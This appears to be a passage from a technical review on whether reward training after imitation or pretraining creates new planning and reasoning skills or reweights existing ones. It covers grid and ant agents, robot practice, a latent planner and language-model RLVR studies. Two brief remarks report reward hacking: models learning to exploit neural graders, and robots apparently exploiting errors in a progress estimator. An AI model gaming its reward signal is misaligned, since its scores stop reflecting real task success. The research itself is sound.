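The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen network predict the demonstrator's actions. During this training, its input included the whole recording, even the future, which makes the demonstrator's destination much easier to identify. A penalty limited how much of this information the codes could carry, which favored short codes that meant something like "go to blue" and left the individual steps to the frozen network. After training, the switch was nearly always fully on or off, and it turned on when the demonstrator changed subgoals.

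This worked only when the original network stayed frozen. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start of the recording. For the ant, joint training began from the pretrained weights, so pretraining alone wasn't enough to preserve the division into subgoals.

The individual codes had a fairly weak effect on the ant. When the researchers inserted a code for a colour partway through a run, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. When the demonstrators had never shown the step from one colour to the other, the code raised success from 10% to 24%. The researchers point out that they collected these codes from noisy samples on other boards, so better-chosen codes might have a stronger effect.

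### Rewarding the choice of controller

Kobayashi and colleagues call the final stage internal reinforcement learning. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that used future activations with a small policy that uses only the activations so far. This policy picks a code, and the frozen network acts under the resulting controller until the switch turns on and the policy picks another code. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the whole list of colours and 0 otherwise.

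An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose that a task requires one exact path of 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step. An agent that chooses at random will follow the path with probability

$$4^{-20}\approx 9\times10^{-13},$$

or about 9 times in 10 trillion. If the agent could instead choose among eight subgoals and carry out each one perfectly, and the task needed three of them in the right order, it would succeed with probability $8^{-3}$, or 1 in 512. After a success, the learning algorithm would also have only three choices to credit, compared with 20 actions.

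In the real tasks, unlike this example, more than one path can succeed, the codes are continuous rather than a list of eight, and a controller can fail to reach its subgoal. Imitation also gives the network a much better start than random movement. Even so, the researchers estimate that the pretrained network would complete the new tasks only about once in a million attempts if it chose one action at a time.

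That is too rare for the policy gradient they used, a version of GRPO, which is also popular for training language models. It compares each attempt with the others in the same batch. If an attempt $\tau$ earns a reward $R(\tau)$, and the batch has mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the advantage is

$$A_\tau=\frac{R(\tau)-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing. With 1,024 attempts per batch, the size that the researchers used for internal reinforcement learning in the grid, only about one batch in a thousand would contain a success.

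The researchers compared several methods over 30 runs each, and plotted learning curves rather than listing final scores.

| Method | What receives the reward update | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | The choice of controller | High success rate |
| Ordinary reward fine-tuning | The pretrained network's individual actions | Fails to learn |
| Controller choice at every step | The choice of controller, without lasting subgoals | Starts well, then fails to learn |
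| Networks trained together | The choice of controller | Success stays near zero |
| CompILE | The choice among segments found by an earlier method | Fails to learn |

CompILE also divides unlabelled recordings into segments, but it works from the raw observations rather than a pretrained network's activations. The researchers adapted it to their own architecture, so a version tuned by its inventors might do better. They measured the ant's success relative to the demonstrator, which completed only 70% of the new tasks, so a perfect score on their graph would mean the ant completed 70% of them.

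Kobayashi and colleagues describe internal reinforcement learning as many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary fine-tuning. The exact speedup can't be calculated from their experiment, because agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning never learned the tasks.

The version that chose a new controller at every step succeeded fairly often at the start, so noise in the controllers helped it explore, but it couldn't turn those successes into a reliable policy. The researchers attribute this failure to the variance of the policy gradient. When an agent makes many choices before one final reward, random variation in each choice adds noise to the update. Holding a controller for many steps reduces this noise because the agent makes fewer choices.

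### Does the network plan its route?

A network that can walk to any requested colour has learned a reusable skill, but it may not be planning. Although the agent must go round walls and avoid the other colours, planning would be hard to distinguish from a good set of habits on a small board with few walls.

The probes show which subgoal the network represents, but not which squares the agent plans to cross. Kobayashi and colleagues compare the skills they found with the planning subroutines in DRC agents, but researchers were able to read a route from a DRC agent and change it. The controllers show that a represented subgoal can govern behaviour over many steps, but not that the network compares ways of reaching it.

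The policy that chooses the controllers may not plan either. In each world, the researchers rewarded one order of colours, which stayed the same when the layout changed between attempts. The policy could therefore learn "after this pair, go to that one" without predicting what would happen if it chose differently. A harder test would be to show the agent a new order each time, or let it choose between orders with different penalties.

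### What reward strengthened

Internal reinforcement learning never changes the weights of the pretrained network or the part that generates the controllers. This matches the toy model of reinforcement, in which the agent only selects from a fixed list of subroutines. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward can select and order skills learned by imitation, but it does not test whether reward improves those skills or joins them into a planner.

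The pretrained network could already reach the colours, but the added network, the metacontroller, also contributed a lot by supplying a compact set of choices and a way to stay with each one. For the ant, the metacontroller also learned from cleaner recordings than those used in pretraining, and noisy recordings made useful codes harder to discover. The ordinary policy gradient had access to the same pretrained network but couldn't make use of its skills, so in this case having the subroutines wasn't enough for reward to strengthen them.

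That is a problem for Turner's story only if the agent has to start with the hardest tasks, and his robot gets rewards for simple tasks first. A success rate of one in a million over six pairs corresponds to a 10% chance of completing each pair. By the same rough calculation, the agent would complete a two-pair task about once in a hundred attempts, or around ten times in each batch of 1,024. It might then learn the short task through ordinary fine-tuning and move on to longer ones. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test such a curriculum, since they wanted to find out what an agent could learn from a single reward at the end.

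### Robots that estimate their own progress

Another way to deal with sparse reward is to give the agent feedback at every step. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) did this with robots whose networks began as PaLI, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model pretrained on images and text but no robot data.

In the first stage, the network learned two things from recordings of successful behaviour. Given an observation $o_t$ and a goal $g$ that the demonstrator reached at a later time $t'$, it learned to predict the demonstrator's action and the number of steps left:

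$$-\log p(a_t\mid o_t,g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log p(t'-t\mid o_t,g).$$

In the second stage, the robot practised. A frozen copy of the network estimated the number of steps left, $d(o,g)$, before and after each action, and the reward was the difference:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g).$$

If a robot is pushing a blue block towards a red one and the estimated number of steps left falls from 30 to 27, the robot receives a reward of 3. If the block then slips away and the estimate rises to 35, it receives −8. When the estimate falls below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success. One person could therefore supervise several robots, mainly to put back blocks that fell off the table.

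These estimates can be detailed. In a simulated task where one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg, the network predicted that the task would soon succeed until the socket began to slip. The slip was barely visible in one camera view, but the prediction immediately spread over a range of possible recovery times.

Practice raised success rates substantially. The table gives approximate figures for tasks on a tabletop.

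| Task | After imitation | After practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, with 10% of the recordings | 45% | 75% | A tenth as much robot time again |
| Real blocks, with 20% or 80% of the recordings | 62–63% | 87–88% | Episodes equal to 3% of the full set of block-to-block recordings |
| Simulated blocks, after imitation on real ones | 22% | 59% | 3% extra episodes |
| Pushing a banana | 63% (after earlier practice with blocks) | 85% | About 8 hours on two robots |

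More imitation helped less than practice. Using eight times as many recordings of the simulated blocks raised the success rate only from 45% to 60%. In the peg task, 5,000 recordings and 2,500 practice episodes gave better results than 10,000 recordings alone.

### Pretraining and the banana

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much pretraining contributed in the simulated block task. They trained policies starting from random weights and from a version of PaLI whose vision and language parts had been pretrained separately but not trained together. Both kinds of policy imitated the demonstrators so badly that the researchers stopped using them. For the practice stage, they kept the full PaLI policy and changed only the network that estimated progress.

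Estimators with random starting weights gave erratic results and produced little improvement when the robot had 20% of the recordings or fewer. The separately pretrained estimator did better, and full PaLI did best. A policy trained on 20% of the recordings with full PaLI as the estimator ultimately outperformed one trained on 80% with the separately pretrained estimator.

So pretraining helped the robot judge its progress. The poor imitators suggest that it also helped the policy, but the practice experiment doesn't test whether a pretrained policy learns more from the same rewards. The experiment also doesn't show that PaLI gained any planning subroutines from pretraining, since better recognition of objects and instructions could explain the difference.

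In the banana task, practice took the robot beyond its demonstrations, which contained only blocks. Blocks behave differently from a banana, which spins on the spot when pushed carelessly. With practice, the robot learned to push the banana in the middle or at the tips so that it moved in the intended direction.

Imitation can't have taught the robot this technique directly, because nobody had demonstrated it. But the robot already succeeded 63% of the time when the banana practice began, and its policy had already been trained through practice with blocks, so reward seems to have refined a general ability to push things. In a simpler simulation, the researchers deliberately recorded a demonstrator that took detours through five points on its way to a target. The imitator copied the detours at first, but with practice it soon took a nearly direct path.

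Neither improvement requires planning. The robot could have learned to associate the banana's position and angle with a good place to push. The method also discounts later rewards by 10% per step, so an improvement ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A network could still learn to look further ahead, but we can't determine from success rates whether it did.

A planner needs to predict consequences, and the estimate of steps left is one such prediction. But a separate copy of the network makes this estimate after the robot has acted, and the learning algorithm uses it to update the policy. The design doesn't require the robot to imagine several pushes and estimate the steps left after each before it chooses an action. The policy learned to make these estimates in the first stage, so it may have kept some of that ability and might use it internally. The researchers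 didn't probe for this.

The reward is also reliable only if the estimates are accurate. Robots that kept practising after their performance peaked sometimes got worse, perhaps because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the estimator.

### A planner built by design

In RP1, a system that Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, describe, the planning steps are explicit. It starts with a world model that has already learned to predict how actions change a scene, and a critic that estimates how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. To make a decision, RP1 begins with a blank plan covering 25 actions. The world model predicts where the plan $\mathbf a_k$ would lead, and the critic gives the outcome a cost $v_k$. The system also calculates the gradient $\mathbf g_k$, which indicates how small changes to each action would change the cost. A small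 network $f_\theta$ then revises the whole plan:

$$\mathbf a_{k+1}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\mathbf a_k+f_\theta(\mathbf a_k,v_k,\mathbf g_k)\big).$$

The clip keeps the actions within a normal range. RP1 makes eight revisions before it acts.

RP1 meets the three conditions for planning, but its designers supplied the planning loop, and training only taught it how to make good revisions. Training adjusts $f_\theta$ by passing gradients back through the frozen world model to lower the final plan's predicted cost. It doesn't use rewards from the environment, despite the word "reinforced" in the name.

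The learned revisions are very efficient. The table shows RP1's success rates with one of the two world models tested, next to the best result from any other planner, including versions of those planners that used RP1's critic.

| Simulated task | RP1, 9 predicted outcomes per decision | Best alternative | Predicted outcomes used by the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching another room, goal 100 steps away | 99.3% | 92.7% | 256 |
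| Moving a two-part arm to a precise position | 95.3% | 80.3% | 9,000 |
| Moving a cube, goal 25 steps away | 92.7% | 80.0% | 9,000 |
| Moving a cube, goal 100 steps away | 85.3% | 77.7% | 9,000 |

The cube scores look better than they are, because an agent that does nothing succeeds on 56.0% of the nearer goals and 45.3% of the farther ones. Sommer and Schilling also used tens of thousands of simulated attempts to choose which saved version of the system to test, although they didn't train on those attempts. They compared RP1 only with other explicit planners, so the results don't show whether a policy without a planning loop would do as well.

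RP1's mistakes are easier to trace because its world model and planner are separate. When it failed to move a cube, the researchers could inspect the predicted outcomes. They found that the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the grasp had missed. They then trained the world model further on recordings of the planner's attempts, including its failures, and retrained the planner. Success on the nearer goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0%. With the other world model, two rounds of this process raised success on those goals from 85.3% to 93.3%. If a robot with a single network misses the same cube, researchers can't tell from its success rate whether it predicted the outcome wrongly, ignored a correct prediction or made no prediction.

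### The missing comparison

None of these three papers varies pretraining and imitation within one architecture and also measures plans inside the network before and after reward training. Kobayashi and colleagues come closest, finding that longer pretraining generally made subgoals more controllable. But they measured this before reward training, and internal reinforcement learning then left the pretrained network unchanged, so probing it again afterwards could reveal different activity but not a subroutine rewritten by reward.

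The comparison suggested for DRC agents, with different kinds of pretraining followed by the same rewards, would also work in their grid. Researchers would have to fine-tune all the weights with ordinary reward training, starting with one-pair tasks so that each network sometimes succeeds. Before and after fine-tuning, they could probe each network for the squares the agent will cross and test whether editing the represented route changes the agent's path.

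## Reward after pretraining in language models

Language models allow something closer to that comparison, because researchers can often study the same base model before and after reward training. Since 2025, they have used these before-and-after studies to debate whether reward selects reasoning that the base model could already produce or creates new abilities.

The two sides define a new ability differently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reward selects among abilities the base model already has. They look for problems that the trained model can solve but the base model can't, even in many attempts, and for reasoning patterns that the base model doesn't produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reward creates new abilities. They also look for problems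 that the model couldn't solve before, but they count a new way of combining old skills as a new skill.

### Rewards for checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing the final number with the solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the model can use any method that gets the answer right.

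*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned this way. DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and each response earned reward for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. GRPO, the algorithm used in the coloured-grid experiments, then compared the rewards of the 16 responses. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders.

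During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often. In the report's best-known example, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, then breaks off, writes that it has had an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek concluded that reward alone had led the model to learn to reflect and search for alternatives.

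### Was the self-correction already there?

R1-Zero's self-correction could have come from its reward training or from its base model, which had already learned from a huge amount of human writing. Yue and colleagues looked for self-correction in base models by sampling 2,048 responses to the hardest AIME questions and picking out correct ones by hand. The correct responses they picked tended to be long and reflective, even without reward training.

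*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that the base model Qwen3-4B-Base used "wait" about 0.3 times per response on AIME problems before training with GRPO and 5.7 times after, so reward made an existing habit about 19 times more common. Neither study used R1-Zero's own base model, but both make it unlikely that reward had to create self-correction. Counting "wait" doesn't show that the model catches mistakes when it rechecks its work, though, so the dispute soon turned to which problems a model can solve.

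### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99.4%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. A model that almost always fails can therefore look very capable if it gets enough attempts.

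Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. Reward training raises that chance to 90% on 70% of the problems, but the model stops trying the approaches that the other 30% require, so its chance of solving those falls to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 60 | 70% | 70% |
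| 256 | 99.4% | 70% |

The tuned model is much more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but the base model can solve more of the test.

Yue and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with reward-trained versions on six sets of maths problems, and ran similar comparisons on programming and on maths problems with pictures. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths set, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

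On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the reward-trained model could. Yue and colleagues found similar results with six reward algorithms. When they made the trained model's choices more random, to match the variety of the base model's responses, it still fell behind the base model at large $k$. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reward training reduced the average number of different openings among 16 responses from 15.6 to 3.2.

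### Lucky guesses and rare decisions

One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by lucky guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked among them at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model had solved 25 problems with an average accuracy below 5%, and at least one response reasoned correctly in 24 of them. The reward-trained model had correct reasoning in 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had it in five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model in four of six. These samples are small, but the programming results support the findings, because code that passes a full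 set of tests is hard to produce by luck.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would have written the trained model's responses. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. The base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexities, similar to the lowest among its own responses. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that reward had made the model favour reasoning it could already produce.

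This test used only two problems, and a few unlikely but important choices can have little effect on an average over a long response. If one token in a thousand has a probability of 0.001 and the others are nearly certain, that token raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%. But the base model would choose it only once in a thousand tries, and the solution might depend on it.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests that such choices matter. It tested power sampling, which makes the base model favour whole responses to which it already assigns high probability. If reward only sharpened the base model's preferences, power sampling should give the same benefit as reward training, but it didn't consistently match the gain on AIME. In one AIME problem, the base model found two families of solutions but missed the overlap between them. When the researchers replaced a few of its tokens with the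 trained model's choices, the response included a check for the overlap and reached the right answer. Yue and colleagues could still call this selection, because a base model may occasionally make the same choices. But reward seems to have changed particular decisions as well as making the model more confident in general.

### Which habits does reward need?

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether the effect of reward depends on habits a model already has. It used Countdown, the number game from the earlier Stream of Search experiments, and two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with low scores. After the same 250 steps of reward training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

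The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written solutions. For example, 32 can be made from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Backward chaining means working from the target, here by using the fact that 32 is 8 × 4. Subgoal setting means aiming to make 8 first. Backtracking means abandoning an attempt such as 30 × 4 because the result is far too large, and verification means checking that the finished calculation equals 32. Before any reward training, Qwen used all four habits much more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

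To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of imitation training, called priming, before the rewards began. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote Countdown solutions that displayed the chosen habits. In one control set the reasoning was empty, and in another it was meaningless placeholder text of the same length.

| Llama's training before reward | Countdown score after reward |
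|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning or placeholder text | About 30–35% |
| Solutions showing all four habits | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same habits, but only wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

The placeholder result shows that Llama needed more than practice at writing longer responses. The last row is more surprising, but it fits the toy model of reinforcement, in which a subroutine needs a reasonable initial share before reward can strengthen it. The examples only had to get Llama to use behaviours such as backtracking. Reward could then reinforce the attempts that used them well.

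When Llama had learned all four habits, backtracking and verification became more common during reward training, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. When the researchers taught Llama only backtracking and one of the two declining habits, that habit persisted.

Priming on Countdown might have taught Llama something specific to the game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing its pretraining. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the four habits and a control set that mostly didn't, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the first set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen from training with reward. It improved much less after pretraining on the same amount of control text.

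This is the best evidence so far that imitation supplies pieces of a search and reward then strengthens the useful ones. It doesn't prove that the habits must come first, because Llama was trained for only 250 steps, with four attempts per problem in each step. Longer training might eventually have produced backtracking without priming.

### Knowing when to check

Reward could also improve a model by teaching it when to use its habits. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making base models imitate their trained versions without changing the base models' weights.

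They first used a trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories of steps, such as checking a result. For each category, they learned a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write that kind of step.

The researchers then ran the two models side by side, with the base model writing the solution. They intervened only when the models would choose different next tokens. In those cases, they used the trained model's activations to identify the kind of step it was taking and added the matching vector to the base model. The table gives results on a set of competition-style maths problems for three models trained from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B.

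| Trained model | How it learned to reason | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reward | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reward | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average across four reward-trained models and three sets of problems. It closed 11% for four models trained by imitating a stronger model. The results for the reward-trained models required steering only 5–12% of the tokens. Steering with a randomly chosen category closed at most 28% of the gap, and steering with random vectors made the base model worse.

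Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation can add new ones. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast. A model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$, so it had learned to solve problems that the base model couldn't.

For the two larger reward-trained models, steering closed 88–94% of the gap on school-level problems but only 49–60% on the two harder sets. Some of the remaining gap may come from imperfect vectors, and some from an ability that the base model lacked. The trained model also had to read every token and decide where to intervene. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps, but choosing them may be a large part of solving a hard problem.

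### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence that reward can create new skills comes from invented tasks, because researchers can control what the model knows about them beforehand. Yuan and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function might reverse a word and another might double its first letter, so applying them in that order to "cat" would give "ttac". A problem's level is the number of functions it combines.

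The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately. They had it solve problems with the definitions visible, kept its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. They then trained copies of this model on some of the functions, using different methods, and tested them on combinations of the other functions.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
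|---|---|---|
| Reward on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reward on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Before reward training on pairs of functions, the model solved about 5% of the three-function problems. The training raised that accuracy, and it raised accuracy with four functions from 1% to about 15%, although the model never practised combining more than two. The improvement carried over to Countdown, provided the model had already learned the game's basic arithmetic steps.

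Yuan and colleagues also offer an explanation for the pass@k results. If a test consists mainly of problems the base model can already solve given many attempts, reward can do little on those problems except improve ranking, and any progress on the rest is hard to see in the average score. They call this the "reranking illusion". On combinations where their starting model's pass@k was near zero, reward raised it substantially.

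Other experiments show that rewarding separate skills usually isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths problems designed to test this, reward made models good at individual skills, but they mostly failed at problems that required two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to training that never rewarded the combination. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports their explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, whereas training on separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

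But rewarding a model for combining skills can fail too. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. When the model had seen worked examples of two-part chains, reward improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reward on the longer chains did not improve its performance, even though it could solve the individual parts.

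This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues only if their model started with no ability to combine functions, but it already solved a few three-function problems before reward training on pairs and had probably seen nested functions in ordinary code. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes knowing every step of a solution from putting the steps together. A model that knows the steps but never combines them produces no complete solution for reward to strengthen. Qu found that a modest amount of training on combinations could fix this and allow reward to produce large gains.

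*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives researchers more control by pretraining a model from scratch on sequences of simple symbol replacements. The researchers know all the permitted replacements, so they can recognise a valid shortcut that never appeared in the training text. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses the same kind of task, reward led the model to collapse several replacements into one step and to reuse these shortcuts. Training the model to imitate its own successes also produced many shortcuts, but a large share of them were invalid. Reward may be more selective because it lowers the probability of failed attempts, whereas imitating successes only adds good examples.

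The shortcuts emerged only if pretraining had taught the model both the individual replacements and how to string them together into procedures that shorten an expression. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that in Countdown, the structure of a combination affects how easily reward can teach it. Models learned solutions that split the work evenly between two parts before they learned long, lopsided ones. They could handle more numbers than in training and some new structures, but one kind of lopsided solution remained unreliable.

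### The edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to find when each side is right. They pretrained small, 100-million-parameter models on artificial word problems about things like animals in a zoo. Every problem had a known chain of arithmetic operations, with 2 to 10 operations in the pretraining problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

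On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward improved the first attempt but never raised pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But rewarding the model on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Reward training on problems that were too easy or too hard didn't reliably have this effect.

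The policy gradient helps to explain why difficulty matters so much. GRPO learns from a question only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With 16 attempts, the probability of this is

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16},$$

which is 81% when the model's chance of success is 10%, but only 1.6% when it is 0.1% or 99.9%. As a model improves, problems that were out of reach can move into the useful range. Selection at one level of difficulty can therefore help to create an ability at the next, much as Turner expected from a curriculum of increasingly hard mazes.

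Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining text covered a new setting, such as teachers in a school, and included only the simplest problems in that setting. When these problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, reward did not extend the model's skills to the new setting. At 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations. An extra stage of next-token training on suitably difficult problems, called mid-training, also helped. On the hardest problems, mid-training followed by reward outperformed reward alone by 10.8% with the same amount of computation.

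Results from 2026 have weakened the case that a fall in pass@k means reward taught nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that training can add new abilities and still lower pass@256, because it keeps reinforcing problems that the model already solves. The formula for pass@k shows why this is wasteful. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

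$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For a problem that the model solves one time in eight, this is about $4\times10^{-13}$ at $k=256$. More reward on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can make the model less likely to try the unusual approaches that other problems require. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

They also followed problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary reward training. The base model may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time. The higher pass@256 on whole sets of problems is therefore better evidence than the number of newly solved problems.

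The base model and the type of problem also affect the outcome. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that, with enough attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved more of AIME than its reward-trained version, but a 32-billion-parameter one didn't. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rarer in pretraining data, reward training expanded the range of puzzles each size could solve. The paper warns that pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, changes with the settings used to generate responses.

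*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) cites earlier work which found that longer reward training can expand what a model solves in unfamiliar areas, where the base model struggles at first. But a strategy learned from reward can be fragile. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports models that learned the intended strategy for their training tasks, then fell back on a less reliable one when the tasks became harder and less familiar.

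### Written reasoning and internal plans

Most of this evidence concerns what models write. In a written solution to Countdown, a model can meet all three conditions for planning by laying out a sequence of operations, predicting that the sequence will miss the target, and changing its answer as a result. But another language model identified the four habits by labeling pieces of text, and a sentence such as "let me check that" may have no effect on the answer. Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder test shows that the content of the examples affected what the model could learn from reward, but it doesn't show that the trained model's answer depended on each written check.

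Reward training can also reduce written verification. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until it reached the target. It still stopped at the right answer, so at least part of the checking must have moved from the text into its activations. A count of written verification would show this shift as a decline in checking.

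Venhoff and colleagues used activation vectors to make the base model write certain kinds of steps, but they didn't look for a plan of several future steps inside the network. Two other studies suggest that reward may not change a model's internal representations much. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training improves arithmetic by altering the model's final output probabilities, while its internal representations of reasoning errors stay much the same. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* finds that a simple linear approximation around the base model often describes the reward-trained model well, with little change in its internal features.

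Both findings fit the idea that reward mostly reuses what pretraining built. But they don't rule out a new planner, because a small change in weights could connect an existing prediction to a choice it didn't affect before. Researchers could detect such a connection by patching the same model before and after training on reward alone. The rhyme experiments didn't make this comparison.
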